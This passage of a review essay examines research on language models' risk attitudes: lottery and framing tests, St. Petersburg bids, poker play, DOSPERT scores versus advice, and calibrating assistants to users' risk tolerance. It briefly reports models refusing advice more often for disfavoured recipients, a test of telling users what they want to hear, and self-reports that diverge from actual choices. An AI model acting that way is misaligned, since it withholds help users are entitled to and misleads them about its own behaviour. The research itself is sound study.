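The most striking case is GPT-4.1, which chose decisively between gains but seemingly at random between losses when the odds were stated, and did the reverse when it was shown past payoffs. The seemingly random choices may not have been random, because the formula has no term for the order of the options, and a model that always picked the first one would also get a value near zero. The human figures pool hundreds of people, so they could also look random if half the people firmly preferred one option and half the other. The human value for losses at stated odds is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 189.

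Replacing stated odds with past payoffs moved all seven models away from expected payoff and closer to human choices. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but large for the conversational models. It was also large for most of the smaller open models, including some trained to reason, so training for reasoning does not guarantee stability. People instead followed expected payoff more closely when they saw past payoffs. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, which suggests that the length of the list was not the problem.

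Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often partly reversed this shift. The prompt called for a letter "plus" an explanation, so a conversational model could choose A or B before doing any mathematics. Ge and colleagues did not test whether explaining first would have helped.

They attribute the split between the two groups to training in mathematical reasoning. Their best evidence comes from pairs of related open models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had decisiveness values of 57 for gains and 0.01 for losses at stated odds, while the version trained for mathematics had 1,000 and 403. A larger Qwen pair showed the same pattern. But reasoning models usually also write out their working before they answer, and these comparisons don't separate the effect of doing so from that of the training. Three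 pairs of gambles are also too few to firmly establish that models in general divide into two kinds, although the division held across three different opening phrases in the prompt.

### Which changes are irrelevant?

The loss questions in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* present different prospects from the gain questions, rather than the same prospects reworded, so a consistent chooser may treat the two differently. Someone who dislikes risk could take a sure $3.50 over an 80% chance of winning $5, and would also accept a sure loss of $3.50 over an 80% chance of losing $5, because the sure loss is safer and is smaller than the gamble's average loss of $4.

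This person scores zero on the study's measure of consistency between gains and losses. To get a perfect score, a chooser must pick the gamble for gains exactly as often as they reject it for losses. Someone who maximizes expected payoff does this, but so does someone who takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss, as prospect theory predicts, or someone who flips a coin both times. Ge and colleagues found that the framing of gains and losses affected people less than it affected conversational models, but their score cannot rule out that people showed the pattern Tversky and Kahneman described. Some of the "inconsistent" models may have been cautious in both cases.

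In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked five models to choose between options of equal expected value in written scenarios about gains and losses. Payne concludes that prospect theory "emerges" in language models, and suggests that they acquired the bias along with language. A preference for the safe option in one scenario could be ordinary risk aversion, so it isn't evidence of a bias. A switch from safe choices with gains to risky choices with losses is better evidence, if nothing else in the scenario gives a reason to switch.

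A description can be incomplete even when the outcomes match. In the best-known framing problem, the sure option for fighting a disease is described either as 200 of 600 people being saved or as 400 people dying. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the sure option look better than the researcher intended. Changing which outcomes the descriptions mention can strengthen, remove or reverse the effect in people. However, DeKay (2026) reports in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that the effect in people persists when both versions are complete. The "at least" reading can therefore explain part of the effect at most, and a fair test of a model should also use complete descriptions.

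Other changes in presentation affect choices in ways that are much harder to justify. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models images that had no bearing on the payoffs and then had them choose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' estimates of the chance that the risky asset was good barely moved and stayed close to the correct values, which suggests that the models did not treat the images as evidence about the asset. Testing whether a model estimates the odds correctly therefore does not show that it will use them consistently.

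A model's apparent risk preference can also depend on the form of the answer. A post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, describes models that pick the safer of two gambles when asked to choose but put a higher price on the riskier one. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the two imply opposite rankings. The post advises against relying only on the highest reasoning settings to fix this, and recommends checking both forms of answer in any system that both recommends and scores options.

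### When the answer ought to change

Consistency also requires a model to respond when something relevant changes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested this in June 2026 with the St. Petersburg game, a puzzle that is about three hundred years old. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on, doubling each time. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is then $2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds exactly $1 to the expected value:

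½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum has no limit, so a player who cared only about expected value would pay any price to play. People typically offer only a small amount, which is sensible because half of all games pay $2. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained such offers by supposing that extra money matters less to people the more they have. With logarithmic utility (an r of 1), someone who owns $100 should pay up to about $8, and someone who owns $10,000 up to about $14.

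Huang and colleagues asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a game. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models named a finite sum, with a median of $10. At a temperature of zero, 25 did, with a median of $20. These answers look like human ones. To test whether something like human caution produced them, the researchers changed the game and checked whether the bids changed as research on human decisions predicts.

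In one version, the game stopped after 20 tosses and paid $2²⁰, or about $1 million, if none had landed heads. The expected value of this version is exactly $21. At a temperature of 0.7, Huang and colleagues classed 26 of the 28 models as "computationally rational", which here mainly means bidding $21.

That bid is reasonable on its own, but not from a model that offered $10 for the original game. The short game pays the same as the original when heads comes up within 20 tosses and less when it doesn't, so nobody should pay more for it, whatever their attitude to risk. Given the median of $10, at least eleven models must have bid more for the short game. A likely explanation is that $21 is easy to calculate, while the original game has no finite expected value, so models bid the kind of amount that people usually name. In another experiment in the study, 23 models still made finite bids for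 the original game when the prompt asked for the expected value first, which fits this explanation.

When models were told they had $100 or $10,000 to spend, only five raised their bids moderately with wealth, as Bernoulli's theory predicts. Thirteen were classified as bidding everything they had, even though a player who pays her last $100 for one game loses money 63 times out of 64.

In a third version, the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times at the same price, so she could afford at most $100 a game. Thirteen models at the higher temperature and 15 at the lower bid the full $100. At that price, the player has less than a 3% chance of getting the $10,000 back. When the models calculated the expected value first, the number bidding $100 rose to 22. *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models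 can tell a single gamble from a repeated one. Playing many times is a good reason to accept more risk per game, but spending the whole $10,000 on this game goes far beyond a sensible adjustment.

The last change gave the player an occupation, which was sorter of farm products, nurse or computer systems manager. Only four to six models, depending on temperature, bid more as the occupation's typical income rose. This is weak evidence against the other models, because a job title is a poor guide to savings and it could be reasonable to bid without guessing at them.

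The "human-like" category has a similar weakness in the 20-toss game, where it requires a lower bid than in the original game. The 20-toss limit affects about one game in a million, and for a player with logarithmic utility and no other money it reduces the game's value by far less than a cent. Someone who bid $10 in both games would be consistent and still fail the test. Huang and colleagues took their standards from earlier research and did not ask people the same questions, so the bids that are wrong by any standard are more informative than the number of human-like ones.

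They also tried two ways of making the models more human-like. The first was to add the words "Imagine you are a human" to the question. Across 28 models and four changes to the game, at a temperature of zero, the number of human-like results rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, and the number at a mathematical limit fell from 53 to 40. Of the 112 results, 73 stayed in the same category and five moved further from the human pattern. At the higher temperature, the number of human-like results rose less, from 17 to 22.

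The second intervention was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. At a temperature of zero, tuned models bid less than their untuned versions in 25 of 48 comparisons, but only five of 42 results were human-like, up from two. At 0.7, human-like results fell from three to one. The comparison used only three pairs of Qwen models, and Alibaba appears to have already tuned one of the supposedly untuned models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, because its name lacks the "Base" found in the other two. Both interventions lowered some bids without reliably changing how the models responded to the game, so a lower bid after an instruction is poor evidence that a model has adopted a more cautious attitude.

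### Persistent styles in poker

Rong and colleagues tested whether models have a lasting style and also adjust it to circumstances. They had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet all their chips at any time. They counted how often each model entered a hand by choosing to put money in before any shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage. Each model first played against copies of itself in 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered 18% to 23%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between.

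These differences were larger than the variation between one model's sessions, and they mostly persisted when the six models played one another. The two extremes moved further apart, as GPT-5.4 played more hands and Gemini played fewer. This is better evidence of a persistent style than repeated answers to one lottery would be, because the cards, positions and opponents' bets kept changing. But the prompt's wording stayed the same, so the experiment cannot show whether the styles would persist under a different prompt.

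Rong and colleagues then raised the compulsory opening bet in steps from 10 chips to 200 while every player still started with 1,000. With each step, the share of hands Claude entered fell, by about 4.8 percentage points on average, and Claude also raised less. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed. Most models also played fewer hands when one player started with only 500 or 100 chips and the others kept 1,000. GPT-5.4 kept entering hands but raised less, and Gemini again hardly changed.

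Rong and colleagues point out that Gemini's steadiness could mean that its play already suited every situation or that it ignored information it should have used. The other models' changes are ambiguous too. The best way to play a hand depends on bet and stack sizes, even for a player who cares only about the average number of chips won, and the prompt told every model to consider stack sizes. A player with 100 chips also has less to lose than one with 1,000. Playing fewer hands can be either caution or a poker mistake, so the researchers would need to compare each model's play with the best risk-neutral strategy for the same stacks to tell which it was.

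## Whether a test score predicts behaviour in other tasks

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast behaviour outside the test. Consistency is a weaker property, which means only that a model gives similar answers when someone repeats the test or asks related questions in the same format. Consistency is necessary for predictive validity, since an inconsistent score can't predict much, but it isn't sufficient. A model that answers 6 out of 7 to every question about risky hobbies is perfectly consistent, but its score helps a user only if high-scoring models also behave differently when she asks them for something. Similarly, a model can keep the same style through thousands of hands of poker without that style predicting what it would advise someone who is thinking of quitting her job.

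Models now commonly make consistent choices within a single test format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Prediction is harder when the format changes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict behaviour in the final rounds of games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The most consistent errors were in predicting how much money the model would earn for itself.

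A model's test score can also predict its behaviour in one task but not in another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models which recipient they preferred in every pairing of 72 possible donation recipients, and separately had them rank 36 of the recipients directly. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. When a simulated user asked in a new conversation which of two recipients she should give to, the models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked low.

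The researchers then told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no relation. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences had no detectable effect, though the experiment was too small to detect a slight one. These preferences were not about risk, and their high correlation with donation advice isn't surprising, because the request for advice closely resembled the preference question. Still, a stable preference predicted advice almost perfectly and performance hardly at all, which suggests that a risk score also needs to be checked separately against each use.

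### Questionnaires and advice

Fish and colleagues studied whether test scores predict the advice that models give. They ran eight evaluations on each of 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Two were questionnaires, DOSPERT and a set of 53 risk questions from an international survey. Two were sets of price lists, one with $10 prizes and one with prizes of $1,000 or more. The other four used dilemmas that people had described in their own words, such as whether to pay for training in a new career when the time and money might go to waste. The researchers took 26 dilemmas from public logs of chatbot conversations, and 254 participants wrote another 508 about their own lives. For each set, the models wrote advice in one evaluation and rated pairs of ready-made replies in another, with one reply from Grok 4.20 and one from the more cautious GPT 5.6 Terra.

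To score the written advice, another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared two replies to the same dilemma and judged which was riskier. A standard formula for ranking competitors (the Bradley–Terry model) turned these verdicts into a score for each model, so that

P(A's reply is judged riskier than B's) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the two models' scores. Grok 4.20 scored 0.53 and GPT 5.6 Terra −0.56. Leaving ties aside, the formula gives Grok's reply a 75% chance of getting the riskier verdict.

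Fish and colleagues kept 29 models that had answered at least 95% of a set of risk problems correctly and had given reasonably stable answers on every kind of evaluation. Among these models, DOSPERT scores predicted both how risky a model's advice was and how highly it rated the riskier of two replies. Lottery scores predicted neither. On the participants' dilemmas, the correlations with DOSPERT scores were about 0.40 for written advice and 0.53 for ratings.

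The pattern in people was similar but weaker. Fish and colleagues recruited 840 participants and kept 547 after checks for attention, comprehension and AI use. The 254 who had written dilemmas rated replies to them, and the other 293 wrote advice on those dilemmas. DOSPERT scores weakly predicted which reply people preferred (a correlation of 0.13). Lottery choices, some of which paid real money, did not predict this preference, which is consistent with what Frey and colleagues found about questionnaires and lotteries. Neither measure predicted the riskiness of the advice people wrote for others.

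Fish and colleagues conclude that questionnaires designed for people have "amplified" predictive power in models. Each extra point on DOSPERT was associated with an increase of 0.53 in a model's preference for the riskier reply, on a scale from −2 to 2, and of 0.17 in a person's. The difference between these slopes is only borderline significant, given their standard errors of 0.165 and 0.085. The correlations for models and people differ partly because the human data are noisier. Each model's scores average thousands of answers, while each person filled in the questionnaire once and rated two pairs of replies.

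The effect on advice is modest in practice. Fish and colleagues also classified replies by whether they recommended the riskier or the safer option. Each additional DOSPERT point was associated with a rise of about five percentage points in how often a model recommended the riskier option. The 29 models' scores span only 1.28 points, so this estimate implies a difference of about 6.5 percentage points between the least and the most risk-tolerant models.

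DOSPERT may also be better at separating companies than at separating one company's models. The correlation between DOSPERT scores and the riskiness of written advice is only about 0.1 across the ten OpenAI models and about the same across the seven Claude models. It is higher across Google's six models, at about 0.66, but all three groups are too small for a precise estimate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the riskiest advice of all 29 models on the participants' dilemmas, despite a below-average DOSPERT score.

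The same analysis tested whether models told people what they wanted to hear. The DOSPERT score of the person who wrote the dilemma had no detectable effect on the advice, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the model's own score. The models saw only the dilemma, so this result doesn't show that they would ignore a risk tolerance the user stated.

The advice scores depend on an AI judge, whose verdicts exactly matched the participants' own for 66% of reply pairs, compared with 39% for random verdicts. Two other judges ranked the models almost identically, as did a scoring method designed to remove the influence of writing style. The link between DOSPERT scores and the dilemmas remained under two rewordings of the prompts and grew stronger when models reasoned for longer. At the lowest reasoning setting, DOSPERT scores no longer reliably predicted written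 advice.

Fish and colleagues then checked whether their results held for seven newer models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed the screen. The other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fell loosely around the trend line from the original 29 models. This is a fair test because the line was already fixed, but all five models came from companies already in the sample, so they can't show whether the line would hold for a new developer.

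More capable models gave more consistent answers. Fish and colleagues compared the consistency of 52 of the original models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. They found a significant relation for seven of the eight evaluations and a weaker one for the small lotteries. More consistent answers make a score easier to interpret, but the large-stakes lottery scores did not predict advice, even though more capable models answered those lotteries more consistently.

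### Why the lotteries did not predict advice

The small lotteries offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 against sure payments in whole dollars. Suppose a model always picks the higher expected value and takes the sure payment when the two are equal. For the 25% chance, worth $2.50 on average, it refuses $2 and accepts $3, so its certainty equivalent is taken as the midpoint, $2.50. The same method gives $7.50 for the 75% chance. For the 50% chance, the model refuses $4 and accepts $5, which gives $4.50, or 5% of the prize below the expected value. The average shortfall over the three lotteries is 1.7% of the prize. Of the 29 models, 14 have exactly this score, so the score can't be used to predict which of those 14 will give bolder advice.

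With the larger prizes, the same 14 models differed more from one another, with average certainty equivalents from 5% to 44% below the expected value. Running a matching test on people would be impractical, because such prizes are too expensive to pay out and Holt and Laury's subjects reacted far less to large stakes when the money was hypothetical. The wider spread among models may not be due to prize size alone, since the large-stakes test also used finer steps for the sure payments and included a 1% chance of $10 million and a 1% chance of $1 billion.

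| Model | DOSPERT, 1–7 | Riskiness of written advice | Small lotteries (% of prize) | Large lotteries (% of expected value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | 0.53 | −1.3 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | 0.25 | −4.3 | −43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 2.94 | −0.23 | −1.7 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.93 | 0.43 | −2.0 | −51 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 2.54 | −0.56 | −1.7 | −39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.49 | −0.21 | −1.0 | −39 |
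| GPT-4.1 | 2.46 | 0.65 | −3.3 | −40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.27 | 0.04 | −1.7 | −42 |

In the last two columns, a more negative number means more caution. Even the large-stakes scores did not predict advice, although the lottery prompts were requests for advice ("Which option should I pick?"). DOSPERT scores predicted advice better, even though they came from questions about the models' own preferences.

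The mismatch between DOSPERT scores and lottery choices is clearest in the Claude models, most of which scored high on DOSPERT but were cautious with the large lotteries. Claude Opus 5 rated its likelihood of going whitewater rafting at high water as 5 out of 7, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1 and cited its programming for safety. Yet both recommended a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Grok 4.20 answered 6 to the rafting question and chose the gamble.

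Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's answers to the DOSPERT questionnaire reflect openness to new experiences and its lottery answers reflect caution about money. But they got similar results using only the questionnaire's financial questions, which counts against that explanation.

The size of the prizes may be part of the explanation. Someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility would value a 1% chance of $10 million at less than $5,000, so taking the sure $30,000 is good advice for almost anyone of ordinary means. A model could recommend it for that reason and still encourage the same person to change careers. Its large-lottery score would then depend partly on how rich it assumes the user is, which matters little for its answers to most of the dilemmas.

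### Drones, patients and portfolios

A nurse who gives a seriously ill patient a low priority may be willing to take risks, or may not have noticed how ill the patient is. Lotteries avoid this ambiguity by stating the odds, but most real decisions come without them. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate perceived risk from the response to it by having each model both rate the danger of a situation from 0 to 100 and act on it.

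Sun and colleagues tested six models, each from a different company, and 100 people on three simulated tasks. The first task was to steer a drone across a grid with walls and an unseen wind. The second was to watch a patient's vital signs change and assign one of five levels of urgency. The third was to divide money among three assets after seeing 60 past price movements for each. Sun and colleagues sorted the actions in each task into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5). For each danger rating a model could give, from 0 to 100, they estimated the average category of its actions. The model's risk attitude score is the average of these estimates. If two models both rate a patient's danger at 60, the one that assigns the more urgent level counts as more cautious at that rating.

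Most models acted consistently within a task. Averaged over the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its usual category 99.7% of the time among cases it rated as similarly dangerous. Grok 4 had the lowest average, about 80%. Sun and colleagues then ranked the models in each task from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6).

| Rank | Drone | Triage and portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
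| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

Without Grok 4, the models rank in the same order in all three tasks. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), is then 1.00 (p = 0.017). With Grok 4 included, W falls to 0.62 and the p-value rises to about 0.10. Sun and colleagues report only the W without Grok 4, but they disclose the exclusion and give Grok 4's ranks.

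The agreement among the other five is unlikely to be luck. Three random rankings of five models would match perfectly only once in 14,400 tries, or about once in 2,400 if any one of six models could be dropped first. The reported p-value is much larger because it comes from an approximation that works poorly for so few models. The result is much weaker evidence about models in general. Even if the six were a random sample, five of them keeping their place would be compatible with anything from about 36% to nearly 100% of all models doing so. Ranks also don't show whether neighbouring models differ by a lot or hardly at all.

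Grok 4's results would also matter most to a company choosing a model. If the company had tested the six models on the drone task and rejected Grok 4 as the most aggressive, it would have rejected the most cautious model for triage and investment. With a consistency screen set in advance, as in the study by Fish and colleagues, the company might have excluded Grok 4 with good reason, since it chose its usual category only 66% of the time in triage. But it did so 97% of the time in the portfolio task, so erratic choices there can't explain why it moved from one end of the ranking to the other.

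The drone task may be a poor measure of caution. Sun and colleagues counted moves up or down as cautious corrections for the wind and moves to the right as aggressive progress toward the goal. But the wind pushed the drone left or right, so moving up or down didn't correct for it and may often have been a way around a wall. The models also rated the danger only after finishing the flight, so the rating could reflect how the flight went.

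In all three tasks, a model can also look more aggressive just because it gives higher danger ratings. Suppose two models always take the same actions, but one rates the danger of each situation at 80 and the other at 50. The first will seem to accept more danger when it acts. If it gives higher ratings in every task, it will also rank as more aggressive in every task. Sun and colleagues could check for this by comparing the models' actions in identical situations, without using the ratings.

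They present the stable ranking as the equivalent of a human trait that persists across situations. But they report no ranking test for their 100 participants, and when Frey and colleagues gave people several behavioural tasks, the results agreed very little from one task to another. Both studies found that models vary less than people. In the study by Fish and colleagues, the standard deviation of DOSPERT scores was 0.31 among models and 0.72 among people, though averaging repeated answers reduces the models' spread.

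### Whether the two studies conflict

Sun and colleagues found that risk attitudes carried over between drone, triage and portfolio tasks, while Fish and colleagues found that lottery choices did not carry over to advice. Both results can be true. Sun and colleagues' tasks differ widely in subject but share a format, in which the model reads data, rates the danger and picks an action. Fish and colleagues also found that evaluations of the same kind tended to give similar results, and that the kind of evaluation mattered more than the particular version. A risk attitude may carry over more easily from medicine to finance within one format than from a lottery to a conversation about the same person's money.

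Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, appear in both studies' results. Sun and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.5 more cautious in all three tasks. Fish and colleagues found the same order in their lotteries, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on DOSPERT and gave riskier advice. One pair of models can't establish a pattern, but a bank that chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its caution in a simulated portfolio could find that it gave customers riskier advice than GPT-5.2 would have.

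Both studies compare different models, which helps in choosing one. Someone who wants one model to suit many users needs to know whether a change in that model's test score goes with a change in its behaviour, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt of 11 models and compared each model's questionnaire answers with its play in a card game, where turning over more cards means taking more risk. Answers to a general personality questionnaire predicted essentially nothing about a model's play. Answers about what the model intended to do in the game correlated with its play at 0.22 when the questions and the game were in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. Across the four kinds of behaviour studied, which included risk-taking,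 honesty and flattery, the link between intentions and actions broke down for most models when the questions and the task were in separate conversations.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues applied the same edits to the internal activations of four small open models while the models answered questionnaires, including DOSPERT, and while they played two gambling games. Edits derived from descriptions of personality or of risk-taking people clearly shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but clearly shifted the gambling in none of 40.

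This finding is consistent with the link between DOSPERT and advice, because the researchers tested games, not advice, and a model's advice may change along with its description of itself. But it means that a prompt or edit that makes a model describe itself as cautious could leave its choices as risky as before.

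## What it means to adopt a user's risk tolerance

To tell whether a model has adopted a user's risk tolerance, researchers have to check whether its choices move in the direction the user asked for and carry the right amount of risk, in every kind of decision the user delegates and for as long as the task lasts. Steerability is how far a request can move the model's choices, calibration is whether those choices end up at the amount of risk the user wants, and adherence is whether they stay there.

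A model can meet any one of these requirements and still fail another. Suppose a cautious saver should have 30% of her money in stocks, and an assistant recommends 75% to people who say nothing about themselves. When she says she is cautious, it recommends 60%. The advice has moved in the right direction, but it still puts twice as much of her money in stocks as it should.

Another assistant might recommend 30% to everyone. That happens to be right for one cautious user, but her bolder brother should have 75%. A researcher who tested only cautious profiles would not notice the problem.

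An assistant could also match her risk tolerance on savings but then urge her to leave a secure job for a start-up, which she would consider reckless. To match her across kinds of decision, it has to allow for her taking more risk in some areas than in others. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites a German survey in which a single common factor explained about 60% of the variation in people's willingness to take risks across areas such as driving, health and careers. A good deal of the variation therefore depends on the area, so an assistant that applied one "cautious" setting to everything would be wrong in some areas.

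Finally, an assistant might put 30% in stocks and never trade again. If stocks double while the rest of the portfolio stays flat, they will make up 46% of it. The assistant would have had to sell some stocks to keep her risk constant. The assistant that chose 60% could hold exactly that share for twenty years, and it would be wrong for her the whole time. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes another way risk-taking can change. If an agent has to stop once its resources run out, that limit can alter its choices even though its goals stay the same.

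### How much risk is "moderate"?

The 30% and 75% in these examples are close to what a standard rule of portfolio theory gives for two different attitudes to risk:

stock share = excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is how much more stocks should earn than a safe asset in an average year. Risk aversion is the coefficient r from the CRRA formula, and the variance is the square of the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. With an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, the variance is 0.0324. An investor with an r of 2 should hold 0.05 / (2 × 0.0324), or about 77%, in stocks. One with an r of 5 should hold about 31%.

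The rule comes from weighing the extra return against the cost of the risk. To an investor with a share s in stocks, the portfolio is worth about as much as a safe asset that pays an extra

s × excess return − ½ × r × s² × variance

per year. The return grows in proportion to s, but the cost of the risk grows with its square. Beyond a certain share, each further dollar in stocks costs the investor more than it adds, and the rule gives that share.

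The simple version assumes CRRA utility, one risky asset and one safe one. The investor knows the risky asset's expected return and volatility, neither changes, and one year's return doesn't help predict the next. She can trade at any time without costs, and she has no wages, other property or planned purchases. Under these assumptions, the right share of her wealth to put in the risky asset doesn't depend on her age or how wealthy she is. Merton (1971) extended earlier results of this kind to other utility functions, other assumptions about prices, and investors with additional income.

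Small changes in the inputs greatly affect the recommended allocation. The lecture notes *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* use historical American figures of 8% for excess return and 20% for volatility. At those values, someone with an r of 2 should hold only stocks.

A word such as "moderate" doesn't settle any of this. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce three model portfolios from the brokerage Charles Schwab, in which "conservative" means 30% in stocks, "moderate" 60% and "aggressive" 80%. If bonds and cash count as the safe asset, and we again use 5% and 18%, the moderate portfolio suits someone with an r of about 2.6. In lottery experiments, however, people's r is typically between 0.3 and 0.5. Under the rule, a person with an r of 0.5 would put 309% of her savings into stocks, borrowing more than twice her savings to do so.

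An r of 0.5 is moderate for small lotteries but very aggressive for a pension. Two assistants told to "take moderate risk" could therefore produce very different portfolios that are both defensible. Testing calibration needs a target from outside the model, such as the user's own choices in the same kind of decision or a portfolio she picked after seeing its possible losses.

### Attitude, beliefs and capacity

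The stock share alone doesn't reveal an assistant's attitude to risk, because different causes can produce the same share. All four rows below assume a volatility of 18%. In the last row, the assistant keeps 40% of the savings in the safe asset for a purchase the user must make, and applies the rule to the rest.

| What differs | Risk aversion | Expected excess return | Savings set aside | Share in stocks |
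|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 5% | 0% | 77% |
| Attitude | 3.33 | 5% | 0% | 46% |
| Belief about returns | 2 | 3% | 0% | 46% |
| Capacity for loss | 2 | 5% | 40% | 46% |

An assistant that forecasts lower stock returns than a user does can thus look more cautious than she is, even if they have the same attitude to risk. She might tell it to be bolder until it recommended 77%. Under the assistant's forecast, that allocation suits someone with an r of 1.2, so if the forecast was right, she would be taking more risk than she wanted. If the forecast was wrong, the solution is to correct it. Researchers can separate risk attitude from forecast by asking the model for its return forecast, or by stating the expected return and volatility in the prompt, as the odds are stated in a lottery.

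Risk capacity is how much loss a person can afford. *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* (Davies, 2017) distinguishes it from risk tolerance with the example of Christy, who invests $1 million for ten years. If she never needs to spend any of the money, only her tolerance matters. If she must spend all of it on a single purchase at the end of the ten years, her tolerance is the same, but she should take less and less risk as the date approaches, and almost none in the last few days.

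Yearly withdrawals of $50,000 reduce her capacity further, especially after losses. If the portfolio falls to $600,000, each withdrawal takes more than 8% of it, compared with 5% at the start. She has somewhat more capacity if she is free to skip a withdrawal. Davies argues that for most investors, capacity limits the right amount of risk more than tolerance does, because they will need to spend much of what they have saved.

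This makes adherence harder to test. An assistant that kept Christy's stock share constant until the day of her purchase would be giving her bad advice. A change in the share counts as a failure only if nothing in her circumstances or in the outlook for returns justifies it.

Advisers disagree about what else belongs in a risk profile. CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling* recommends assessing "risk need" as well as a client's ability to take risk and her emotional response to losses. Davies would usually leave required returns out. If a client can't reach her goals without taking more risk than she can bear, he thinks she should change the goals, because taking more risk makes a disastrous loss more likely.

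### The case for matching the user

So far the user's attitude has served as the target, but an assistant could have reasons to choose differently from her. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, examine the case for matching at length. It has four premises:

1. What a person values, and how likely she thinks each outcome is, do not settle what she will choose.
2. Most people are not risk neutral.
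3. A well-aligned assistant benefits its user in the way she expects.
4. A user's attitude to risk is part of what she cares about, or part of what it means to act in her name.

If all four hold, an assistant that makes risky choices for someone should take the risks that she would take.

Clatterbuck and colleagues support the first premise with an example of two diners, Nate and Kate. Both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there and are certain to get one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one, so an assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not choose correctly for both. Even if valuing reliability counts as one of Kate's tastes, the assistant would still have to find out how much she values it, so the premise still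 holds in a slightly different form. Experiments such as Holt and Laury's provide good support for the second premise.

The third premise can support conflicting choices, because doing what people expect doesn't always benefit them. Many savers would pick the safer investment every time if they controlled each decision, and would probably end up with much less money for retirement. This conflict is one reason financial advisers tend to offer packages of investments instead of asking about every purchase.

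Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Suppose a cautious saver's adviser makes an extremely risky bet with her pension, and it pays off. She has lost nothing if caution is only her method of getting money, but if she also minds being exposed to risk, she has lost something despite the win. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the case for deferring to someone's risk attitude depends largely on this distinction. The usual reasons for respecting people's values extend to safety when they value it for its own sake. Those reasons are much weaker when caution is only a method, and a cautious person may then even prefer to have someone more daring act for her.

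Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of assistant. A proxy agent represents its user, as a personal assistant does when arranging meetings, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer has fixed or tightly limited, and users choose among such tools after seeing how each has performed. Calibrating a proxy agent means matching it to one person, while calibrating a tool means making sure it takes the amount of risk stated on its label. The user is responsible for choosing a suitable tool.

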